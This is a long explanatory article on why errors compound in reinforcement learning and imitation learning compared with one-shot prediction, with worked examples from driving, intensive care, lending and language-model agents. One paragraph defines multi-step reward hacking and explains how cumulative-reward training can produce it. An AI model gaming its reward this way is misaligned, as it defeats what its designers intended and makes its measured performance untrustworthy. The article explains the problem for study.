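# How Failures Differ Between Optimising Long-Run Reward and Making a Single Prediction

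## How does acting for long-run reward differ from making a single prediction?

Reinforcement learning trains systems to act repeatedly and collect as much total reward as possible. Examples include a chess program, a robot that crosses a room and a language model that repairs software by running commands. Supervised learning, the more familiar branch of machine learning, trains systems to map an input to an answer, such as a photograph to the name of an animal or a loan application to a risk score. Unlike a wrong answer about one photograph, which doesn't change the next photograph, a wrong turn of a steering wheel changes where the car is when the system makes its next decision.

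### A photo classifier and a driving policy

Barto and Dietterich's *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* gives the standard account of a classifier. Inputs x come from a fixed probability distribution D(x), and each has a correct output y. The learning algorithm produces a hypothesis h, and a loss function L(y, h(x)) measures how far its answer is from the correct one. For a classifier, the loss is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The aim is to minimise the expected loss, Σ D(x)·L(y, h(x)), so each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs. A classifier with a 1% error rate on photographs from D gets about 10 wrong in 1,000 and about 100 wrong in 10,000, whatever order they arrive in. In one-shot prediction like this, the loss is calculated separately for each answer, and no answer affects later inputs.

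A driving policy has no fixed D. Barto and Dietterich imagine a controller that learns to steer by supervised learning from the recorded actions of a good human driver, a method known as behaviour cloning. Suppose that it steers correctly in 99.99% of the positions that the human visited. In one of the remaining positions, with the right wheels on the edge of the highway, it steers wrongly and the wheels leave the road. The human never drove there, so the recordings contain no example of how to get back, and the car may well crash. The 99.99% figure applied only to positions that the human visited, and the controller's own error has taken the car outside them.

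This is a thought experiment and gives no estimate of how often such crashes happen. Designers can also address the problem. Barto and Dietterich mention that the developer of ALVINN, an early automated steering project, generated synthetic training examples for many car positions, including some far off the road.

### The basic terms

A *state* is the situation at a given step, such as the position and speed of the car. An *action* is what the system does in that state, and a *reward* is the number it receives for that step. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state. A *run*, also called a trajectory or an episode, is one attempt at the task from start to end. The system often sees only part of the state, just as a driver can't see the traffic around the next bend.

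The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + γ³·rₜ₊₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1. The same formula has a shorter form, Gₜ = rₜ + γ·Gₜ₊₁: the return now is the reward now plus a slightly shrunken version of the return from the next step. The *value* of a state is the return that one can expect from there under a given policy. It depends on the policy as much as on the state. The same spot on a motorway has a high value under a careful policy and a low one under a policy that will shortly drift into the barrier.

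A policy's *state distribution* is how often each state occurs when that policy is in charge. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use it to write the total expected cost of a run of T steps as T times the average cost per step under the policy's own state distribution. In the classifier's expected loss, changing the hypothesis changes the losses but not the weights D(x), whereas changing the driving policy changes both the cost in each state and how often each state occurs. Ross and colleagues point out that when the dynamics of the world are unknown and complex, we cannot calculate the state distribution and can only sample it by running the policy. Photographs gathered last year can still test a new classifier, provided that D has not shifted, but positions gathered from last year's driver are a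 much weaker test of a new driving policy.

The *horizon* is the number of steps over which reward counts or a task extends. Some tasks last for a fixed number of steps, and some end when the system reaches a final state. Others go on indefinitely, in which case one can either discount the rewards or use the average reward per step (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on language-model agents, treats the horizon as a property of the task, namely the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. It distinguishes this from the "time horizon" popularised by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. METR's time horizon is a property of a system, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a fixed success rate such as 50%. The two measures can differ because a job that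 takes a person four hours might need thirty actions or three thousand.

### What discounting does

Suppose a driver can change lanes now or wait. Changing lanes earns a reward of 1 immediately and then nothing for three steps, because the new lane is blocked further on. Waiting earns nothing now and 1 at each of the next three steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.44, compared with 1 for changing lanes. At γ = 0, which Murphy calls completely myopic, only the immediate reward counts, so changing lanes is better. Waiting becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.54.

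For long tasks, the values of γ that matter most are those close to 1. A reward 100 steps away is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, at γ = 0.99. The multiplier is less than 0.00003 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.90 at γ = 0.999. A common summary of how far ahead rewards still count substantially is 1/(1−γ), usually called the *effective horizon* (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

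*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) gives a second interpretation of discounting, as a random stop. After every step, the process continues with probability γ and otherwise ends. With γ = 0.99, a run has a 1% chance of stopping at each step and lasts 100 steps on average.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. If every step gives a reward of 1, the total discounted return at γ = 0.99 is 100, and about 37 of that comes from after the hundredth step. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the horizon more strictly, as the smallest number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry at most a share η of the total weight, where η is a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 1% and γ = 0.99, this is 459 steps.

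The choice of γ matters in practice because steps can be short. Murphy's example is a system that acts every 0.1 seconds with γ = 0.95, which looks about 20 steps, or two seconds, ahead. With γ = 0.99, the same system looks about ten seconds ahead. A collision one minute away is 600 steps off, so it counts for roughly a quarter of one percent of its full penalty and would hardly affect training. When the length of the task is known and finite, designers can avoid this problem by setting γ = 1, so that every reward in the run counts in full.

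### Training and use are separate matters

The photo classifier and the driving policy differ in how they are trained and how they are used, two differences that discussions of AI failures often conflate. Designers can train a system on a loss for each answer or on cumulative reward. With either kind of training, people can use the finished system once per input or in a loop where each output partly determines the next input, and all four combinations exist.

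| | Use: once per input | Use: in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| **Training: a loss for each answer** | A photo classifier that labels unrelated pictures | A driving policy cloned from a human's recorded steering |
| **Training: cumulative reward** | TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, as an adviser on one position | TD-Gammon playing a whole game |

The lower left cell is the least obvious. TD-Gammon learned from the outcomes of games, and Barto and Dietterich report that human experts changed how they played certain positions after studying its policy. An expert who looks up a single position uses the program once, and its answer doesn't affect which position the expert looks up next. But the advice still depends on the training. The program rates moves by how games tend to go afterwards under its own play, so a human who plays the later moves differently may benefit less from its choice.

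Compounding error occurs when one mistake makes later ones more likely or more serious, so that loss grows faster than the number of steps. It can arise whenever a system's actions affect its later inputs. The cloned driver is exposed to it even though it never received a reward. In the worst case Ross and colleagues give, a classifier that errs with probability ε in the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own driving.

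Whether a system learns multi-step reward hacking depends on how it is trained. In reward hacking, a system gets a high measured reward in a way its designers did not want, and in the multi-step form, earlier actions set up a later reward. Training on a loss for each answer gives an action no credit for a reward that arrives twenty steps later, so that reward does not reinforce the action. A cloned system could still copy such a trick from demonstrations that happened to contain it. Training on cumulative reward can produce the trick without demonstrations, because it gives the earlier steps credit for the later reward, discounted by γ.

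### The contextual bandit

The *contextual bandit* is one case between the classifier and the driver. The system receives a context, picks an action and gets a reward, and the next context does not depend on that action. Murphy's examples are an advertising system, which uses the features of a web page to choose an ad and then records whether the user clicked, and a clinical trial, in which a doctor uses a patient's features to choose between a drug and a placebo.

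As with the classifier, a bad choice loses one reward and doesn't affect later contexts. But the feedback is less informative. A classifier's training example contains the correct answer, whereas a click shows only that this ad worked on this page, and another ad might have done better. The system has to try alternatives to find out, so its actions change what it knows even though they don't change the world. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) distinguishes this problem from full reinforcement learning, where the aim includes controlling how the contexts evolve.

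It is easy to be wrong about whether a real problem is a bandit. If an ad changes which pages a user visits the next day, the contexts depend on the actions, so the problem is not a bandit. An advertiser who trains the system as a bandit anyway is doing *myopic optimisation*, in which each action is scored only on its immediate result and its effect on the next day's browsing is ignored.

### Where language models fit

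Developers train language models in stages, which fall in different parts of this scheme. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of existing text. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, class this as behaviour cloning on a static dataset. The training text supplies the correct preceding words at every point, so the loss can treat each token as a one-shot prediction. In use, the model has to continue from its own words. As with the cloned driver, a poor choice early on becomes part of the input for everything after it.

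The next stage is usually training on human preferences, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model, itself trained on people's judgements, scores the model's response. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a degenerate decision process with a horizon of one: the state is a single prompt, the action is the whole response, and the run ends once the response is scored. This is a contextual bandit described in different terms, so a method with "reinforcement learning" in its name doesn't necessarily optimise long-run reward. *Agent-R1* (2025), which presents a framework for training language-model agents, similarly notes that training on human feedback and training on automatically checkable answers both developed largely around single responses or short reasoning traces. A chatbot that has had only this training and then holds a fifty-turn conversation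 belongs in the upper right cell of the table, next to the cloned driver.

The number of steps depends partly on what counts as an action. Zhang and colleagues count a 500-token response as one action. One could instead count each token as an action, with a reward after the last. Even single-turn training then gives early tokens credit for how the answer turns out. Under either definition, single-turn training involves no outside reaction, such as a file changing or a user replying, between the first token and the last.

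In multi-step reinforcement learning with tools, the model can call a search engine, run code or edit a file, and the result becomes part of what it sees next. Zhang and colleagues write the objective as a discounted sum of rewards over the run, with one reward for completing the task, possibly smaller ones for progress along the way, and zero otherwise. In *Agent-R1*, each step is one round of interaction, made up of an observation, an action by the model and an update of the environment. Training and use in this setting both belong in the lower right cell, along with TD-Gammon playing a whole game.

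Zhang and colleagues assume that only tool calls, not plain text, can change the outside world. This is convenient, and harmless enough for an agent that works alone in a code repository. It fits badly when a person is reading, because what the person writes next depends on what the model has just written. Their survey also lists user messages among the signals that build up during a run.

Rewards along the way are also optional. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), tool-calling and coding agents receive a reward only at the end of a run, and only if they succeed. An agent that issues 200 commands before the tests fail gets a single zero for all of them, even if 199 of them were sensible.

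## Which mistakes cost most when consequences are delayed?

A result from reinforcement learning theory divides the loss in a failed run exactly among the individual decisions, which a single final score can't do. It also explains why a system that makes few mistakes can do far worse than one that makes many.

### The performance difference lemma

Take a reference policy that does the task well. Let V\*(s) be the value of state s under that policy. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return if the system takes action a in s and the reference policy takes over from the next step. The *cost of a mistake* is the difference between the two:

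cost(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

A policy's *regret* is the reference policy's return minus its own. By the *performance difference lemma*, regret is the sum of these costs over the steps of the policy's own runs:

regret = Σₜ E[cost(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here the policy being judged generates the states sₜ and the actions aₜ. When the terms are grouped by state, each state contributes its expected number of visits multiplied by the average loss from the policy's actions there. According to *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023), Kakade and Langford were among the first to state the lemma, in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). They worked with discounted rewards, and *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023) gives a version without discounting, like the one above.

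The proof starts from a single run of T steps, where the shortfall against the reference is V\*(s₀) minus the total reward. Adding and subtracting V\* at every later state splits this shortfall into one term per step, V\*(sₜ) − rₜ − V\*(sₜ₊₁), because the intermediate values cancel and the value after the last step is zero. On average, rₜ + V\*(sₜ₊₁) equals Q\*(sₜ, aₜ), so each term averages to V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ), the expected loss from the action at that step.

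In a three-step example, suppose the reference policy would earn a total reward of 10 from the start. The policy being judged first takes a wrong turn, which earns −1 and leads to a state from which the reference would earn 8, so the mistake loses 10 − (−1 + 8) = 3. Its second action earns 2 and leads to a state from which the reference would earn 6, so it loses nothing. Its last action earns 1 where the reference would have earned 6, a loss of 5. The losses total 8, which equals the difference between the reference's 10 and the policy's total reward of 2.

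The reward lost to each mistake is calculated as if good play followed, even if the policy being judged won't play well. When an early mistake leads to situations where the policy blunders again, the loss from the early mistake includes only the reward that a good policy could not have won back, and each later mistake has its own loss. A bad habit loses no reward if it only appears in a situation the policy never reaches. If the reference policy isn't optimal, some losses can be negative, because the policy being judged sometimes does better than the reference.

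*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) gives regret under discounting as the average shortfall per step divided by 1 − γ, if the average also gives later steps less weight. At γ = 0.99, an average shortfall of 0.02 per step produces a regret of 2.

It is hard to know in advance which states a new policy will visit. Kakade and Langford addressed this problem with a method that improves a policy gradually. They measured how much better the new policy's actions were in the states that the old policy visited. Mixing a small share α of the new policy into the old one produces a gain roughly proportional to α times this measure. The error in that estimate grows with α², and replacing the old policy outright can make performance significantly worse.

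### A policy with 99.5% accuracy that loses more

Accuracy is the share of decisions a policy gets right, so every mistake counts equally. In a task with 100 decisions, all of which come up in every run, a mistake might reduce total reward by 0.1 on 99 of them and by 60 on the other.

| | 99 ordinary decisions | Critical decision | Accuracy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | Wrong 20% of the time | Never wrong | 80.2% | 1.98 |
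| **Policy B** | Never wrong | Wrong half the time | 99.5% | 30 |

Policy A makes an average of 99 × 0.2 = 19.8 mistakes per run and loses 19.8 × 0.1 = 1.98. Policy B makes an average of only 0.5 mistakes per run but loses 0.5 × 60 = 30, about fifteen times as much. With the same accuracy, Policy B would lose only 0.05 per run if its mistakes fell on ordinary decisions.

The ranking also depends on how often the critical decision arises. If it arose in only 1 run in 20, Policy B would lose 1.5 on average and would beat Policy A. The two policies perform equally well when it arises in 6.6% of runs. If every mistake reduced reward by the same amount and both policies faced the same number of decisions, the more accurate policy would be the better one.

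Some mistakes are also worse than others in one-shot prediction, where missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. There, the designer can write how bad each mistake is into the loss function once the correct answer is known. When consequences are delayed, how bad a mistake is depends on what the action leads to and how well the system acts afterwards, so a list of correct answers isn't enough to work it out.

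*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a system that learns to drive near a cliff by imitating an expert. Its training counts every disagreement with the expert equally. If the system drives straight off the cliff, the expert can only go straight on from there, which is very easy to imitate, so the training may favour driving off the cliff.

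In AggreVaTe, the proposed remedy, the learner drives until a random moment, tries an action and hands control back to the expert. The system records the total cost from that moment to the end of the run and learns to choose actions that keep this total low. After enough rounds, the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most about T times the average excess cost per decision that remains in training. This bound is the same kind of sum as in the lemma.

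This remedy can fail because it assumes good play afterwards. Ross and Bagnell imagine two routes to a goal, a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. The expert takes the narrow road. Suppose no policy the learner can represent stays on it. Choosing the narrow road still appears harmless, because the expert would drive it without trouble, while the safe road would take longer. The learner therefore takes the narrow road and eventually falls off. The lemma remains true, but it attributes the whole loss to the later steering errors, which this learner can't avoid, rather than to the choice of road, which it could have changed.

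SEARN, an earlier method, measures an action's cost by trying the action and then letting the learner's current policy continue. This would reveal the danger of the narrow road, but Ross and Bagnell note that such trials can be impractical in imitation learning.

### Dead ends in intensive care

A *dead end* is a situation from which no later action can restore a good outcome. Once a system is in one, every action has the same low value, so under the lemma no further action adds to the loss, and all of it comes from the steps that led there. The run may still continue for a long time, and the system could make many apparently sensible decisions before the failure becomes visible.

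Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, searched intensive-care records for medical dead ends, which they define as patient states from which death is unavoidable whatever treatments follow. In a rescue state, by contrast, the right treatments make recovery certain. Their method identifies treatments to avoid rather than recommending the best one. If a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to a dead end or immediate death, a safe policy should choose it at most 20% of the time.

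Nobody can observe that probability directly, so Fatemi and colleagues estimate it with two neural networks. One learns the value of each treatment when death gives a reward of −1 and everything else gives 0, with no discounting. This value is the negative of the patient's probability of dying after the treatment, given the best possible later care. A value of −0.3 therefore means that at least 30% of such patients would die, and in a dead end every treatment has a value of −1. The other network uses a reward of +1 for recovery and estimates how reachable recovery is.

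The data covered 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Fatemi and colleagues summarised each patient's condition every four hours from 44 measurements. They defined 25 treatments by combining five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They tested the method on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died, none of whom were in the training data.

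The strict threshold, called a red flag, marked as detrimental more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. It also identified 2.7% of the patients who died as already in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Of the patients who died, 32.6% stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

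Many more patients survived than died, so even a low false positive rate matters. If the 48-hour rates applied to the whole test set, about eight patients who died and five who lived would be flagged.

A smaller analysis examined the period around each patient's first flag, comparing 77 survivors with 74 patients who died. The estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The treatments given had clearly lower estimated values than the best five of the 25 treatment options. Fatemi and colleagues take this to suggest that better treatments were available and that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the dead ends.

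Records of past care can't settle whether the flagged treatments caused deaths, because doctors treat patients more aggressively as they get worse, so a harmful treatment and one that accompanies decline can look alike in the data. When a flagged patient dies, nobody learns whether another treatment would have helped, although survival does show that the state was not a dead end. The red-flag threshold for the death network was −0.25, far from the −1 in the formal definition. The study also counted the last record before an imminent death as death, even when the patient had asked for treatment to stop, so some apparent dead ends may partly reflect a decision to end care. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review the treatments it advised against, and they warn against reading red flags as exact dead ends. There is good evidence that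 the flags track deterioration, but much weaker evidence that the flagged treatments caused deaths.

### Loans that change the borrower

A bank's decision on a loan has effects beyond the single prediction of whether the applicant will repay. A default lowers the borrower's credit score, and the borrower brings the lower score to the next application. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what happens when a bank chooses a lending rule by a criterion that ignores this effect.

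In their model, an applicant with score x repays with probability ρ(x). Repayment raises the score by a fixed amount, and default lowers it by another fixed amount. A lending rule's effect on a group is the average change in score across all its members, including those refused a loan, whose scores stay the same.

Suppose repayment raises a borrower's score by 50 points and default lowers it by 100. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits on average only from applicants whose probability of repaying is above 80%. A borrower's score rises on average if that probability is above 67%. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 30 repay with probability 0.9, 20 with probability 0.75 and 50 with probability 0.4.

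| Loans, safest applicants first | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 30 (most profitable for the bank) | +10.5 |
| 50 (best for the group) | +13 |
| 90 | −3 |

These invented figures follow what Liu and colleagues call the *outcome curve*. As the lending rate rises, the average score first improves and then falls, eventually below where it began.

They compared three lending rules. The first maximises profit. The second, *demographic parity*, requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate. The third, *equality of opportunity*, requires equal lending rates among the people who would repay. If every loan that is profitable for the bank also helps the borrower on average, profit maximisation never lowers a group's average score, though the bank may lend too little. Either fairness criterion can raise the average score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

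Demographic parity does harm when it leads to too much lending. If one group is much larger than the other and the bank can profitably lend to 90% of it, cutting lending to that group would cost the bank more than making bad loans in the small group. The bank therefore lends to about 90% of both, and the small group's average score falls by 3 points. Equality of opportunity can also lead to too much lending, and in some populations it leads to less lending than profit maximisation does. No general rule determines which criterion is better for the disadvantaged group.

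Liu and colleagues also find that fairness criteria have more room to help when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, so the result doesn't show that the criteria usually harm the people they are meant to protect. Their model covers only one round of decisions and assumes that the effect of a loan on a score is known. Experiments on credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory, but they also used a model to produce the score changes. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) relaxes the assumption of a known effect by learning from records of what followed earlier decisions.

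*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that delayed effects can also favour fairness. On existing data, giving fairness more weight usually costs the lender something. But suppose that disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point end up, on average, less costly to the lender if they receive a loan than if they are refused. If fairness means minimising the burden on the worse-off group, giving it too little weight then leaves the lender or that group worse off than a higher weight would, and leaves neither better off.

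They also find a case that resembles the cliff. When the lender's loss function counts classification errors, the loss can fall because applicants have become less likely to repay. Someone who is almost certain to default is easy to reject correctly.

### Early choices by language-model agents

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, looked for damaging early mistakes in language-model agents. They mainly tested agents on answering questions with a knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by labelled links. To find the birthplace of a film's director, an agent moves from the film to the director and then to the town. Most questions in their easiest dataset need one or two such moves, and those in a harder one, ComplexWebQuestions, typically need two to four. Each question came with a portion of the graph guaranteed to contain a path to the answer, so missing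 information could not explain a failure.

They compared four ways of choosing a move:

- *Single-step choice* takes the move with the best immediate score.
- *Beam search* keeps the eight partial paths with the best accumulated scores.
- *Lookahead* simulates two steps for each candidate move before choosing.
- *FLARE*, their own method, simulates many paths up to three steps long, has a language model rate whole paths and uses the ratings to revise its estimate of the first move. It makes one move and then plans again.

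Wang and colleagues also identified *myopic traps*, first moves that score well immediately but lead to a region where the answer is much further away or unreachable.

| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Found the answer after an error | Accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
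| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The first three measures combine three datasets, and the accuracy figures average over four language models and two agent frameworks. When Wang and colleagues grouped runs by where the first error occurred, single-step choice and beam search rarely succeeded after an early error, whereas lookahead recovered from errors at every position. The methods performed about equally well when forced to start with a correct move, and all of them failed when forced into a trap.

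The last result is less striking because some traps cut off the answer by definition. The recovery rates are also hard to compare, since each method makes different errors and some are easier to repair. The trap rates can't apply to every question, and probably describe a selection of questions that contain a trap. On ComplexWebQuestions, beam search chose a trap 72.4% of the time and recovered from 11.1% of its errors. If those rates applied to every question, its accuracy would be at most about 36%, but it scored at least 51.3% with the smallest model.

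Beam search chose traps more often than single-step choice did, but answered more questions correctly. Counting first-step mistakes would rank these two methods in the wrong order, much as accuracy did with Policies A and B.

Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad, and that even one step of lookahead can solve some tasks on which every such method fails. The proof places a large reward after the move with the lower immediate score. The same construction defeats lookahead if the reward lies just beyond its reach. With a horizon of 100 steps and a lookahead of three, the worst-case loss is at least 24 times the largest single reward. These results apply to scores that carry no information about the future, so they need not hold for a model that has learned in training which moves tend to lead to reward later.

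The other experiment suggests that training can help. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent completes chores through text commands, a standard step-by-step agent succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A policy that was trained by reinforcement learning and reasoned before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's search. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents must plan explicitly at the time of use to behave coherently over the long range.

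The knowledge-graph tests don't closely resemble most real work because they are short, each move has a fixed result, and the agent can simulate a move's consequences exactly before making it. ALFWorld is closer to real work, since its tasks can require long sequences of actions and some plausible actions lead to dead ends, but it is still a deterministic simulation with a clear test of success. The language models, versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

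The experiments show in isolation how a choice that looks good immediately can close off better options later, which could also happen in longer tasks. Lookahead helps only if the agent can predict what its actions will do. A coding agent can try a change on a copy of the repository and discard the copy if the tests fail, but an agent negotiating with a supplier can't try out an offer and then take it back.

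## How fast do small errors compound?

A policy with a 1% error rate may lose about 1% of the available reward over a long task, or nearly all of it, depending on what happens after a mistake.

### From an error rate to a quadratic loss

Suppose a system learns a T-step task by behaviour cloning, and each step incurs a penalty between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert visits, the clone disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the clone's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most εT². Ross and colleagues started from this result in developing their own method.

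The proof treats the steps before and after the clone's first mistake separately. Before that mistake, the clone has acted exactly as the expert would, so it meets the same situations and the measured error rate applies. The chance that it has made a mistake by any given step is at most the sum of its error rates over all T steps, which is εT. After a mistake, it may reach situations the expert never met, where its error rate was not measured, so the proof assumes the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step. This adds at most εT to the expected loss at each step, so the total extra loss expected over T steps is at most T × εT = εT².

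With an error rate of ε = 0.01 and T = 100, a photo classifier would make one error on average in 100 independent predictions. If instead the first mistake in a 100-step task loses that step and every later one, the expected loss is about 37 steps, because the first mistake falls on step t with probability 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1) and loses 101 − t steps. If each mistake loses only three steps, the expected loss is about 3.

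| Steps in the task | Independent predictions | Each mistake costs three steps | First mistake loses the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 901 |

In the last column, the loss grows about 70-fold from 10 steps to 100, but only 24-fold from 100 to 1,000. Growth is close to quadratic only while most runs contain no mistake, because the loss can't exceed one per step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives the limit as the smaller of T and εT², up to a constant.

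In the example with 100 steps, εT² is 100, well above 37. The loss reaches this bound when the mistakes come early. For example, a clone that always errs on the first step and never on the other 99 also has an error rate of 1%, but it can lose all 100 steps.

Errors can compound in the same way when a system only predicts a sequence. In an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite, a system predicts each output from the one before. If it errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous output, it makes about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions when it has to use its own previous output instead.

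### Recoverability

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on how serious each mistake can be. Let u be the most that one wrong action, in any situation the policy visits, can add to the total cost if the expert takes over at the next step. The policy's extra cost is then at most uTε. A task is recoverable when u is small.

By the performance difference lemma, the policy's extra cost is the sum of the extra costs of its individual actions. Each action adds nothing if it matches the expert's and at most u if it doesn't. If the policy disagrees with the expert on an average fraction ε of its T steps, the sum is at most u × T × ε.

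With u = 3, the bound gives the loss of 3 in the example above. If one action can ruin the whole run, u is as large as T and the bound is again εT². Ross and colleagues point out that u stays small when the expert can return to its usual situations within a few steps.

In the εT² bound, ε is the error rate in situations the expert encounters, whereas in the uTε bound it is the error rate in situations the policy itself encounters. When the cloned driver's wheels reach the edge of the road, an expert might steer back within three steps, so u is small, but the clone may keep steering wrongly and crash. The clone benefits from recoverability only if its error rate is low in the situations its own actions lead to.

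### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' method for gathering on-policy data. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any initial policy.
2. At each step of a run, let the expert act with probability β and the current policy act otherwise. Usually β is 1 in the first round, which makes that round ordinary behaviour cloning. In the simplest version, β is 0 from then on.
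3. Record every situation that comes up in these runs.
4. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each one.
5. Add these situations and actions to the data from all earlier rounds.
6. Train a new policy on the whole dataset by supervised learning, and return to step 2.
7. After the last round, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

Each round adds situations the latest policy reaches, along with the expert's actions for getting out of them. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies does worse than the expert by at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the average error of the single policy that best fits all the rounds together. The guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss function. The error ε can still be large if no policy the learner can represent copies the expert well in all these situations, and more rounds won't fix that.

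Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space. A human steered with a joystick, and a simple linear controller learned to steer from a small image of the screen. Behaviour cloning kept falling off the track, and more laps of demonstrations didn't improve it. Ross and colleagues say this is because most of the human's laps were very similar, so they contained little about how to recover. The controller may also have been too simple to copy the human exactly. DAgger used one lap of about 1,000 images per round. Its policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. SMILe, an earlier method that randomly mixes the policies from successive rounds, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

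In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned policy never learned what to do when Mario stood right against one, and he often stayed stuck there. DAgger's policies encountered this situation during training and learned to get out of it. Under them, Mario travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a full 4,200 to 4,300. The best version let the expert act half the time in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on. It probably did best because the expert's actions freed Mario and produced more varied data.

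In a third test, on handwriting, errors had much less room to compound because only a small part of each input depended on the system's last answer. The image of the next letter stayed the same whatever the system had predicted. A system that read each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Using the previous letter as an extra clue raised this to 83.6% with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger.

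DAgger requires an expert to provide the right action for every situation the learner reaches, including situations a competent person would never enter. The Mario experiment collected 5,000 examples per round for 20 rounds, which is easy for a planning program but would be a great deal of work for a person. A person who labels steering must also judge the right angle without feeling the effect of the correction, because the learner is driving. The learner also makes mistakes while the data is being collected, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a motorway. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models, with a stronger model as the expert.

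### How much data a long task requires

Both bounds treat the error rate as given. In practice, the error rate falls as designers collect more demonstrations, which can make a large difference. Ross and Bagnell illustrated quadratic loss with a task in which a policy with error rate ε does badly, but Rajaraman and colleagues show that behaviour cloning solves that task perfectly after one demonstration.

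They showed that for any learner given n demonstrations of T steps each, in an environment with |S| states, the expected loss in the worst case is at least proportional to |S|T²/n. Doubling the length of the task then requires four times as many demonstrations for the same loss. The bound holds even if the expert is deterministic (it always takes the same action in a given state at a given step). It also holds if the learner can act in the environment and consult the expert during n runs, as DAgger does. Behaviour cloning matches the bound when the expert is deterministic, so in the worst case no interactive method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

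Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, explain why error can grow with the square of the number of steps, T. At each step, there is a chance of about |S|/n that the learner meets a state where it has never seen the expert act and has to guess. In the worst environment, it can't recover from a wrong guess. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is about |S|t/n, and adding this up over T steps gives a total proportional to |S|T²/n. This worst case doesn't contradict DAgger's better guarantee, which depends on mistakes being recoverable.

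The learner can do better if it knows the environment's dynamics, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each next state. A driver who has left the road needs to know what the steering wheel does to plan a way back. MIMIC-MD, an algorithm from the 2020 paper, copies the expert in states the demonstrations cover. In other states, it chooses actions that keep its behaviour over the whole run as close as possible to an estimate of the expert's. Its loss is at most proportional to |S|T^1.5/n, so when the task doubles in length, keeping the same bound requires about 2.8 times as many demonstrations instead of four times as many.

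The 2021 paper proves that no algorithm can improve on the power of 1.5 in general when there are at least three states. But the loss can fall to about 1/n, whatever the length of the task, if the expert is known to be optimal, the environment has three states and reward comes only at the end. When the dynamics are unknown, an optimal expert doesn't improve the worst case.

### When length costs little or nothing

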